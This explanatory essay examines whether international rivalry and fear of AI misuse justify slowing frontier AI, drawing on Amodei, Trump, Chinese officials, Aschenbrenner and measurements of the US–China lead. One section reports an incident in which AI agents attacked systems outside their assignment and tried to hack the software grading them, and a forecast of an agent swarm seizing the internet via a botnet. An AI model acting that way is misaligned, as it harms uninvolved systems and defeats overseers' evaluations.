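# Do international competition and the fear of terrorist misuse justify slowing frontier AI development?

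## The question and the terms it uses

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the training that produces them. On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. President Donald Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. On Monday the Chinese government objected too, but to Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation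 and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, as Castillo and Chan reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

### Two fears and four positions

The dispute involves two separate fears. The first is that a rival government will get the best models first and so gain military, economic or political power over everyone else. The second is that a non-state actor, meaning a person or group acting without a government's authority, will use a model to do harm it could not have done before. The usual example is terrorists building a biological weapon.

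The fear of a rival is much the same in Beijing as in Washington. Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, published an essay the day after Amodei published his. *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (Korea Times, 2026) quotes Chen's warning that "certain nations and organizations" can now find software vulnerabilities at scale, which he considered a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. He was referring to American models. Chen also wrote of "hostile forces and individuals with ulterior motives", a phrase that covers both foreign governments and lone attackers. Grouping them together is a problem because a state that falls behind can train its own models, whereas a terrorist group almost certainly has to use someone else's.

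People draw opposite conclusions from each fear. Trump treats the rivalry with China as a reason to press on. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his concerns about AI, treats it as a reason for both countries to slow; otherwise, he told the Associated Press, "we risk running the same race with China, which could be equally dangerous". People also disagree about how to respond to misuse by attackers. Amodei lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks that prevention needs time to catch up with. Castillo and Chan report that Chen's ministry responded to hostile use of AI by calling for "accelerating the establishment of a system for preventing and managing AI security risks".

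| Position | Holder | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry is a reason to press on | Donald Trump, US president | America leads China and the winner in AI wins overall, so slowing would give the advantage away. |
| Rivalry is a reason to slow | Jacob Coxon, former Anthropic employee | Two countries racing to build minds they do not understand endanger each other, so both should slow. |
| Misuse is a reason to slow | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Capabilities that attackers could use are growing faster than the safeguards, so the safeguards need time. |
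| Misuse is a reason to build defences faster | Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security | Hostile actors can already use AI to find and exploit weaknesses, so the country must speed up its protection. |

The fit is loose in places. Amodei names misuse as a risk, but the two developments that changed his mind were AI systems helping to build their successors and an incident in which AI agents attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack. His essay therefore gives less support to someone who fears only terrorists than its list of risks suggests. He also holds a version of the defensive position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel from November, Amodei (2026) expects AI systems to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Chen may mean rules and agencies as much as technical defences.

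Trump cites competition with China as a reason not to slow down, but he also denies much of the danger. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that he told the head of the chipmaker Nvidia that "the whole thing is a hoax". If that were true, slowing would be pointless whether or not China had an AI industry. The argument about China is relevant only to someone who accepts that the danger is real and still thinks slowing would make matters worse.

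### Misuse, loss of control and uplift

Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with an AI system, as when a criminal has a model write code to break into a hospital's network. The model does what its user wants. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can stop in time.

The incident that alarmed Amodei is a small-scale warning of loss of control. In July 2026 a swarm of agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets unrelated to their assignment and tried to hack the software that graded their performance. Amodei grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries about a more capable swarm with the same faults. He thinks such a swarm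 could, within six to twelve months, take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That is a forecast by one well-informed person whose company is in the race, and the incident is evidence of the misbehaviour but not of the scale he predicts. Chinese officials are considering the same sort of outcome. Mint reports that the country's cyberspace regulator has updated its safety framework to stress monitoring whether AI could advance beyond people's ability to control it.

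Fear of misuse depends on uplift, which is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when they use AI, compared with other available help. As an invented example, suppose a novice has a 4 per cent chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and a 6 per cent chance with an AI model as well. The uplift is two percentage points. A model that can describe the procedure may provide no uplift if the textbooks also describe it and the hard part is carrying it out in the laboratory.

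### A halt, pacing, restricted release and export controls

Slowing means any deliberate reduction in the rate at which frontier capabilities grow, and its extreme form is a halt. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, asked for one in November 2026. She wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and to ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in every field, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

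Pacing means slowing development by a limited amount without stopping it. In Amodei's version, companies keep training models but take enough time to align them (make them act as their developers intend), and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. He does not regard this as a mild form of Ansari's proposal. In the November sequel he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Evidence that a halt would fail or would have too many drawbacks is therefore not yet evidence against pacing.

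Restricting release differs from slowing development, because a company can train a model as quickly as it can and then withhold it or let only selected customers use it. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down*. Anthropic had proposed making such restrictions compulsory before it proposed pacing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes the plan, which was published in June.

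Withholding a model can keep it from terrorists, but it does much less to prevent loss of control, because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were under evaluation at the time, so a ban on selling them to the public would not have prevented the attack.

Restricted release also works only if the developer keeps control of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour. When a developer publishes the weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025, anybody can download, run and modify the model, and the developer can neither recall the copies nor see what people do with them. China promotes this way of sharing AI abroad. President Xi Jinping proposed an AI open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies in September, according to the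 Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*. An American rule on who may use American models would not apply to a Chinese model whose weights are already public.

Export controls are meant to slow AI development in other countries. The United States limits China's purchases of advanced chips and the machines that make them, though it licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors. These limits don't require American companies to train more slowly. Amodei supports both slowing frontier development at home and keeping the chip restrictions. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he also wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

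Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. A developer might give a strong model a million mathematics problems, collect the worked answers and train a cheaper model to reproduce them. This takes far less computing power than reaching the same ability from scratch, so distillation offers a partial way around chip controls. The NSA, CISA and FBI, three American security agencies, accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation in a September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies name variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets, which are roughly the models people mean by American frontier AI. They accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique but object to evading access restrictions and breaking the terms of use. The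 Korea Times reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and pointed out that many AI companies distil.

The measures can also conflict. In comments to The Korea Times, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington wanted it from Beijing while restricting China's access to computing power. A good argument for export controls may therefore not be a good reason to seek a joint slowdown.

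### Who does the slowing

The phrase "slow down" also leaves open who would slow down. One company can do so alone, and David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told Amodei and his peers that they were setting the pace and didn't need the government to reduce it. But if the other companies carry on, the frontier advances nearly as fast as before and the cautious company falls behind. Its competitors might still imitate it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which one firm's good practices attract recruits and customers until its competitors adopt them. He admits that this strategy works best for a leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic acted on its own in September by letting outside evaluators work inside the company, which makes a promise to slow down easier to check but doesn't itself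 slow development.

A country can slow all its AI companies at once, which a single company cannot do. An American law would bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so none would lose ground to the others by complying. Amodei's second step, coordination among companies in democratic countries, has the same aim, but he notes that some forms are legally difficult without government support (presumably because competition law limits what rivals may agree). Neither measure would stop the foreign competitor from continuing.

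Rivals can also slow down together. Coxon wants this, and Amodei lists it last among his steps, warning that compliance would be difficult to verify. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In November Trump and Xi also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. None of these agreements commits either country to developing AI more slowly.

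Trump's argument is strongest against one country slowing alone. If China slowed by the same amount, the American lead (how long China takes to match the best American models) need not shrink, and he would need another reason to refuse, such as a belief that China would cheat. Coxon's argument supports mutual restraint but gives America little reason to slow while China races. The risk of losing control of AI can give a single company a reason to hold back whatever others do, because its own model might cause the harm.

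### What it takes to justify slowing

A danger is not enough to justify slowing. The harm that slowing avoids must exceed the benefits it delays and the risks it adds, and the balance must be better than that of the best alternative measure. In symbols, let *H* be the expected harm that a measure avoids, *B* the benefits it delays or forgoes and *R* the new risks it creates, all on one scale. The net value of the measure is

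*V* = *H* − *B* − *R*.

Slowing is justified if its *V* is higher than that of every other available course, including doing nothing, for which *V* is zero.

Slowing has to be compared with the alternatives as well as with doing nothing. Suppose that slowing would avoid 60 units of expected harm from misuse but cause 30 units of loss through delayed benefits and added risks. Its net benefit is 30, so it is better than doing nothing. Now suppose that restricted release would avoid 50 units of harm and cause 10 units of loss. Its net benefit is 40, so the case for slowing fails even if its supporters are right about the danger. Doing both would not help if adding slowing to restricted release avoided only another 15 units of harm and still caused 30 units of loss. If the danger were loss of control instead of misuse, the ranking could easily reverse, because restricted release would then avoid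 much less harm.

Each of the quantities is disputed. Avoiding a harm is different from postponing it, so *H* depends on what people do with the time they gain. Amodei makes this point against the 2023 proposals to pause AI, arguing that the models of that period were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers use it for alignment. An opponent of slowing down can accept all of this reasoning and still doubt that the companies would use the time that well.

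Even advocates of slowing say that *B* is large. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If his forecast is right, a year's delay would lead to a great many preventable deaths. If it is too optimistic, slowing would do less harm than he supposes. *R* is mainly the chance that a rival overtakes, and it depends on who slows and by how much. A month's delay by a country with a comfortable lead adds little to *R*, but a long halt by one country alone could add a great deal.

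The answer also depends on whose gains and losses count. Trump speaks of America's advantage, and Chen of China's security. Someone who counts everyone's gains and losses might support a measure that makes both countries safer but narrows the gap between them, while someone who values national advantage for its own sake might oppose it. Two people may therefore agree on every estimate and still disagree about slowing.

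## The argument that slowing would let a rival win

Trump's case against slowing depends on five premises, only some of which he has stated. In its strongest form the argument runs:

1. Advanced AI gives the country that leads in it a large advantage over others, and perhaps a lasting one.
2. The rival is close behind.
3. The rival will not slow if we do.
4. A rival that took the lead would use its advantage against us.
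5. That outcome is worse than the extra risk we run by hurrying.

If all five claims are true, a country that slows gives up power to a hostile government and gets too little safety in return. "We" here means the United States and its allies, though an official in Beijing could make the same claims with the countries swapped.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known version of this argument in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give a military advantage comparable perhaps only to that of nuclear weapons. He thinks China can catch up by building data centres faster than America and stealing its algorithms, and that any treaty would be too unstable to hold. He says he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, but the record of dictatorships makes him unwilling to trust it. However,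 he wants America's lead to be long enough that it could stop for, say, six months at a dangerous moment and still be ahead.

Members of the Trump administration have been blunter. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects their statements to argue against them. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan describes a race for global dominance in which the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain broad military and economic benefits. Vice President JD Vance has worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, stated the fifth premise almost word for word when he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

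### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the first four premises, though the company now wants to slow down. The paper appeared in May, four months before Amodei called for pacing, and describes two ways the competition could go.

In the first scenario, Washington tightens its controls on chips and chipmaking machines and makes distillation much harder. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. An American company releases a much more capable model that year, and Chinese companies don't match it until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to repair their software and write the rules, and Beijing has a reason to negotiate about safety.

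In the second, Chinese companies keep smuggling chips, renting computing power in foreign data centres and distilling American models, and their own models trail America's by only a few months. China's industries and army adopt AI faster than America's do, and Huawei and Alibaba build many data centres in poorer countries to run cheap, adequate Chinese models.

The scenarios differ in how much American hardware and model output reaches China. American companies develop AI at full speed in both, so neither scenario shows what the United States would lose by slowing down. They support export controls better than they support haste. In the second scenario, China gains ground by deploying models that are still slightly worse than the American ones, although the introduction suggests that China might overtake the United States. Slowing frontier development would do little to prevent American firms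 from competing in deployment, because they could keep deploying the models they already had.

Anthropic also argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing. It wants a long lead partly because that would allow more caution, a view Aschenbrenner also holds. Of the people quoted here, only Hegseth says outright that speed should take priority over alignment.

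### What a decisive advantage would require

A decisive strategic advantage is one large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A country whose air force is twice as good as its enemy's doesn't have such an advantage if the enemy can still destroy its cities.

For AI to confer such an advantage, several things must all be true. AI must speed up military research enormously. The leader must turn the results into working weapons, or into overwhelming economic power, before the rival catches up. The weapons must be able to neutralise a nuclear arsenal. The leader's government must be willing to use them or threaten to use them. The AI must also do what that government wants.

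Aschenbrenner models the first two conditions on the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Situational Awareness forecasts that superintelligence will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. If research ran ten times as fast as usual, a two-year lead in AI would be worth 20 years of ordinary progress, about the margin the coalition had over Iraq. A three-month lead would be worth only two and a half years, and research would have to run 80 times as fast as usual for it to be worth 20.

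Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of months could be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace. His first example is hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces, which is a sensible choice because hacking, unlike most weapons, needs no factories. The coalition beat Iraq with equipment it had already built and soldiers it had already trained. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, makes a related objection in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He argues that however intelligent a system is, it learns new things about the world through experiments, which take time and equipment. Aschenbrenner concedes that there will be frictions, but he expects robots to remove many of them by building the factories as well as working in them.

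The nuclear condition looks the hardest to meet. Aschenbrenner imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles, and thousands of interceptors for each missile that gets through. Arbel and Tokson doubt it, because many of China's nuclear systems are not on networks that an AI could attack. Nobody has evidence about weapons that don't exist, but the attacker would have to find almost everything, because a single surviving submarine might be enough to deter an attack. Arbel and Tokson also warn that a government that expected to lose its deterrent might attack before its rival's advantage was complete, and Aschenbrenner agrees that the temptation to strike first would be tremendous.

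AI can matter a great deal without being decisive. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, a lead of a few months would have been enough for China's government to use it against American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the vulnerabilities. But the advantage would have shrunk as the defenders caught up, and a country should accept less danger to keep a temporary advantage than to avoid permanent subjection.

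### Leaking knowledge and self-improving AI

The law professors Arbel and Tokson object that AI competition has no finish line, as a race would. The AI Action Plan compares it with the space race, which had an obvious end when astronauts walked on the Moon. In AI, whoever has the best model one year must still have the best model the next. They argue that the only lasting way to win would be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission, and that officials who want this should say so. Anthropic also describes the contest as ongoing and considers the word "race" misleading.

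Arbel and Tokson's other objection is that knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up also speeds up its competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked, but competitors now knew that the approach succeeded, and DeepSeek released a model of the same kind four months later. Leads have lasted for decades in some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but these depend on factories and on skills that engineers learn by practice. Competitors can learn an algorithm from a paper or by hiring someone who knows it.

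In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), who teaches law at Peking University, builds a broader case on the same observation. He attacks what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that governments must give up safety rules to win the AI race. This belief assumes that a lead would last, that safety rules would cause serious delay, and that the gain in security would outweigh the dangers of lightly governed AI. He disputes the first assumption by citing a leaderboard on which users compare chatbots, where the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.3 to 1.7 per cent in thirteen months. Those figures end in February 2025, and a small difference in users' preferences can hide a large difference in performance on hard tasks, so judging how long a lead would last needs better evidence. Abiri is also careless in places, as when he writes that Meta's Llama-3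 model leaked within days but cites a news report from March 2023 about an earlier model.

If a leader's progress does speed up its followers, slowing is less risky than the argument assumes. A country that progresses mainly by copying will close the gap when the leader slows, but to overtake the leader it must do original research. Slowing is therefore more likely to lead to parity than to defeat, at least at first.

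The best answer to Arbel and Tokson is that AI may soon improve itself. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one of them eight months behind, and some measure of ability doubles every four months. The leader is always four times as capable as its rival. If AI then takes over AI research and the doubling time falls to one month, the leader will be 256 times as capable after eight months. These numbers are invented, but they show how an eight-month lead could become overwhelming without getting any longer.

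The follower still reaches each level eight months late. Arbel and Tokson rely on this when they say that competitors will catch up once their own systems begin to improve themselves. They also expect diminishing returns. The lead lengthens only if the leader improves faster than the follower does when it reaches the same stage, and Anthropic argues that computing power would make this happen. A company with more chips can run more experiments and more AI researchers, find better algorithms and so get more from each chip. Anthropic cites an estimate that America would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI industry if Washington tightened its restrictions. Electricity might favour China, though. Aschenbrenner notes that China built about as much new generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

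None of this helps a leader that cannot keep its secrets. A rival that stole the weights of an automated AI researcher could start its own intelligence explosion at once. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Arbel and Tokson know of at least one theft of proprietary data from a major AI company and suspect others. If American security is that poor, the next American breakthrough would also help China, and time spent securing the weights may protect the lead better than the same time spent on a stronger model.

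AI could give the leader a decisive advantage, but only if self-improvement is fast, the leader has much more computing power than its rivals, and its security holds. A large but temporary advantage is far more likely.

### Whether China is racing towards general AI

American officials usually describe the goal of the competition as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. If China isn't trying to build AGI, the claim that it would continue while America slowed needs rethinking.

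China's leaders talk about competition in AI. In 2017 the government set a target of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and calling AI a strategic technology at another session in April 2025. Abiri also finds a Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice in the final rules on generative AI, issued in July 2023, which kept the censorship requirements but dropped a plan for general licensing in advance. He cautions that Beijing deliberates in secret, so scholars must infer its intentions from public statements and changes to the rules.

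China's plans are mostly about spreading AI through the economy. Its main AI strategy, the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, aims to do this much as an "Internet Plus" policy did for the internet from 2015. Graylin describes targets of 70 and later 90 per cent adoption across industry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the policy does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but that wording does not suggest a crash programme, and the Chinese term can mean simply "general-purpose AI".

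China's government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, a step Transformer describes as necessary for any serious state effort to build AGI. The country's economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Transformer, sees Chinese developers "racing along other axes of progress: efficiency, adoption, and physical integration". By physical integration he means AI in robots and other machines.

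China's laboratories are more ambitious than its government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, so Graylin's estimate that only one or two Chinese laboratories share the American goal looks low. Chinese laboratories have much less money than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock-market listing, at a time when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs an institute for general AI in Beijing, thinks that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

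Graylin's most interesting evidence that China isn't sprinting towards AGI is that it declined to buy Nvidia's H200 chips when Washington offered to allow it. He thinks the H200 is about twice as good as Huawei's chips, but Beijing preferred to keep the market for its own chipmakers. A government in a hurry to reach AGI, he argues, would have taken even a chip that was 5 per cent faster. This does count against a sprint, but not against a longer contest, in which a country might well accept a delay to free itself from a supplier that could cut it off. Chinese companies seem to have wanted the chips. Anthropic reports that executives at top Chinese laboratories name the shortage of computing power as their main constraint, and that one of them called the effect of American chips "huge, really huge".

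China may be concentrating on adoption because it doesn't believe in AGI, or because it doesn't yet have the chips and capital to pursue it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that staking everything on computing power would make no sense for laboratories with so little of either. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Communist Party would "wake up" as AI grew more powerful and make an extraordinary effort to compete. AI Plus doesn't rule that out. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the party asks what a technology can do for its goals in five years' time. Such a party could change its plans quickly if AGI began to look useful and close.

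Graylin replies more directly to the claim that China would never hold back. He says China already regulates AI more strictly than America or even Europe. Its internet regulator has checked 700 or 800 models before release, and developers are liable for the harm their systems cause. These rules show that Beijing will accept some burden on its AI companies, but many of them concern propaganda, labelling and addiction, and they apply to products rather than to the growth of capabilities. Graylin himself says they haven't slowed Chinese companies much.

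All this evidence concerns what China does while America is racing to develop AI. Nobody has observed whether China would slow if America did, because America has never tried it. But the evidence does undermine the idea that any American delay would immediately give China the lead. A country that wants useful AI in its factories and follows the frontier at a distance would probably carry on much as before if America slowed.

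### How the risk of haste changes the answer

In his remark, Hegseth ranks two dangers without quantifying either. Which one ranks higher depends mostly on how likely one thinks loss of control is.

Let *L* be the harm of losing control of AI and *D* the harm of domination by a rival. Suppose that hurrying brings a probability *p* of loss of control. Slowing removes a fraction *f* of that probability, but it raises the probability of domination by *d*. Leaving aside delayed benefits and other costs, slowing reduces the expected harm if

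*f* × *p* × *L* > *d* × *D*, or equivalently *p* > (*d* × *D*) / (*f* × *L*).

In a hypothetical case, slowing removes a quarter of the risk of losing control but adds ten percentage points to the risk of domination. Domination counts as 100 units of harm and loss of control as 200.

| Probability of loss of control when hurrying | Expected harm that slowing avoids | Expected harm that slowing adds | Better course |
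|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 1 | 10 | Hurry |
| 20 per cent | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| 40 per cent | 20 | 10 | Slow |

Two people can accept the first four premises and still reach opposite conclusions if one puts the probability of loss of control at 2 per cent and the other at 40. The threshold above which slowing is better also depends on the size of the lead and how bad domination would be. If the lead is large enough that slowing adds only two points to the risk of domination, the threshold is 4 per cent. If domination would be as bad as loss of control, the threshold rises to 40 per cent. Aschenbrenner gives a reason to think the two harms are similarly bad. Past dictators had to fear coups and uprisings, but one with a perfectly obedient robot army might rule for ever.

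The dangers are partly connected, though the calculation treats them as separate. A rival can dominate the world with AI only if it keeps control of that AI, so some of the futures in which China develops it first are disasters for China as well. This weakens the case for hurrying if American and Chinese systems are equally hard to control, because the US would face the same danger of losing control if it won. The case is stronger if the rival is more careless. Anthropic says that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. That suggests weaker safety work, although a laboratory may run tests it doesn't publish.

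Defending haste with the strong version of the first premise raises a further difficulty. A lead of a few months is decisive only if AI improves itself very fast, which is also when developers have the least time to notice that a system has gone wrong. Arbel and Tokson describe building superintelligence before solving alignment as "a race toward a brick wall". If self-improvement is slow, the risk of losing control is lower, but so is the benefit of being first. Assumptions that increase the winner's expected gain therefore tend to increase *p* too.

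Aschenbrenner proposes hurrying now to build a lead that America can use later. He writes that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, whereas a two-year lead would let the country slow down when that mattered most. The plan makes sense if the leading country can recognise that moment and is then willing to stop. A government that has refused every earlier delay for fear of China may find the next one just as hard to accept. Abiri summarises the attitude as "win first, tidy up later" and objects that nobody can recall or repair a powerful system that has escaped control.

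Abiri also argues that good rules needn't cause much delay. After a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, biologists who had voluntarily stopped some genetic experiments resumed them under graded safety precautions, and decades of productive research followed. If AI rules work as well, the rivalry with China is no reason to reject them. But this argument gives only limited support for slowing, because rules that cause little delay also give researchers little extra time to solve alignment, which is what Amodei wants pacing to provide.

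### Who benefits from the race story

Critics also charge that AI companies promote the race with China because it helps them avoid regulation and win government money, and Transformer presents substantial evidence for this. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions from the government. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, when California considered a bill to make developers safety-test their most powerful models, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A group funded by Meta ran advertisements on the same theme in 2025. OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and uses it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules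 for training data.

Washington seems receptive. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. Aschenbrenner has an interest too, since soon after publishing his essays he started a hedge fund that invests in the energy and chip companies a build-out would enrich. Transformer has a less direct interest. It discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation worried about catastrophic risks. Under an earlier name, the foundation also supported some of the think tanks that shaped President Biden's chip controls.

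The companies use the race argument to support different policies, however. Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world, including China, while Anthropic says the way to win is to withhold chips. In September 2026 Amodei also called for regulation, which the race argument is meant to prevent. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* quotes his view that the best way to pace development is to regulate every American frontier company, including those unwilling to cooperate.

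His opponents then attributed that to self-interest as well. David Sacks accused him of regulatory capture, which means using rules to protect an established company from newer rivals, and pointed out that AI companies face enormous liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. Trump instead asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. Both remarks appear in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Critics have now accused both those who want to race and those who want to slow down of self-interest, and some of the accusations are probably true.

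The argument can be sound even if the people making it stand to gain from it, because its premises are about chips, armies and governments, and are true or false whoever states them. If OpenAI would warn about China whether or not China was a threat, its warning isn't evidence either way, so the threat has to be judged on other evidence.

Self-interest matters most when outsiders can't check what someone says, as with Altman's claim about a secret Chinese project. The officials were right to want proof. A company may also choose which facts to present, so a reader of Anthropic's scenarios should ask what it left out, such as a scenario in which America slows. Anyone can check the compute estimates and the text of China's plans without trusting the people who cite them.

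## How long the American lead is and how much delay it allows

80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". Star-Telegram's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans* reports that the Treasury Secretary gave a shorter estimate, three to six months, in April 2026. A lead that short leaves little room for delay, but a month of American delay brings China a month closer only if China keeps up its pace, and Chinese companies get some of their speed from following American ones.

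### What the measurements compare

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 the highest-scoring model has always been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Estimates from 2026 are broadly similar. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months, and Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that it was "several months or more".

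Epoch AI also compares open-weight models from any country with the best closed ones. It estimates that the open models have lagged by four months on average since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three months. The open gap can differ from the Chinese gap, even though most leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, because the two are measured over different periods. An average that goes back to 2023 can hide a recent narrowing.

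Converting scores into months can also mislead. Open models trail the frontier by an average of eight points in 2026, and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, eight points is nearly seven months of progress, but the measured lag is four months. Because the frontier advances in jumps, a model can match the best one from a few months earlier and still score far below the current best. In an analysis of 447 models, SPAR (2026) found that the US–China gap varies almost fivefold depending on the metric.

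Most of these figures probably understate the American lead. Epoch dates models by their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lead for this reason, though that figure is one analyst's judgement. Exaggerated test results are a less likely source of error. SPAR found that companies report scores five percentage points higher than independent testers do, but this gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies.

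The gap also varies from task to task, which an average hides. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites data showing that Chinese models can do about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks tracked by one measurement company, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. American models keep their advantage on the most complex tasks. In ChinaTalk's view, China is closest to America in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software with little supervision. If so, the lead is shortest in a skill that matters for both hacking and automating AI research.

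Model scores don't measure factories, drones or trained engineers. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that a lead matters when it changes what one country can do to another, for instance if China could attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor repair. A seven-month lead on an index gives little evidence of whether a country has that kind of advantage.

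### Computing power and copying

America is much further ahead in computing power than in models. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. In reasoning set out in ChinaTalk, the think tank estimates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past. It estimates that distillation lets China make up about six and a half of those months, which leaves roughly the gap that Epoch measures.

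The gap in chips may widen. Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, according to an analysis that Anthropic cites and The Decoder reports. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings.

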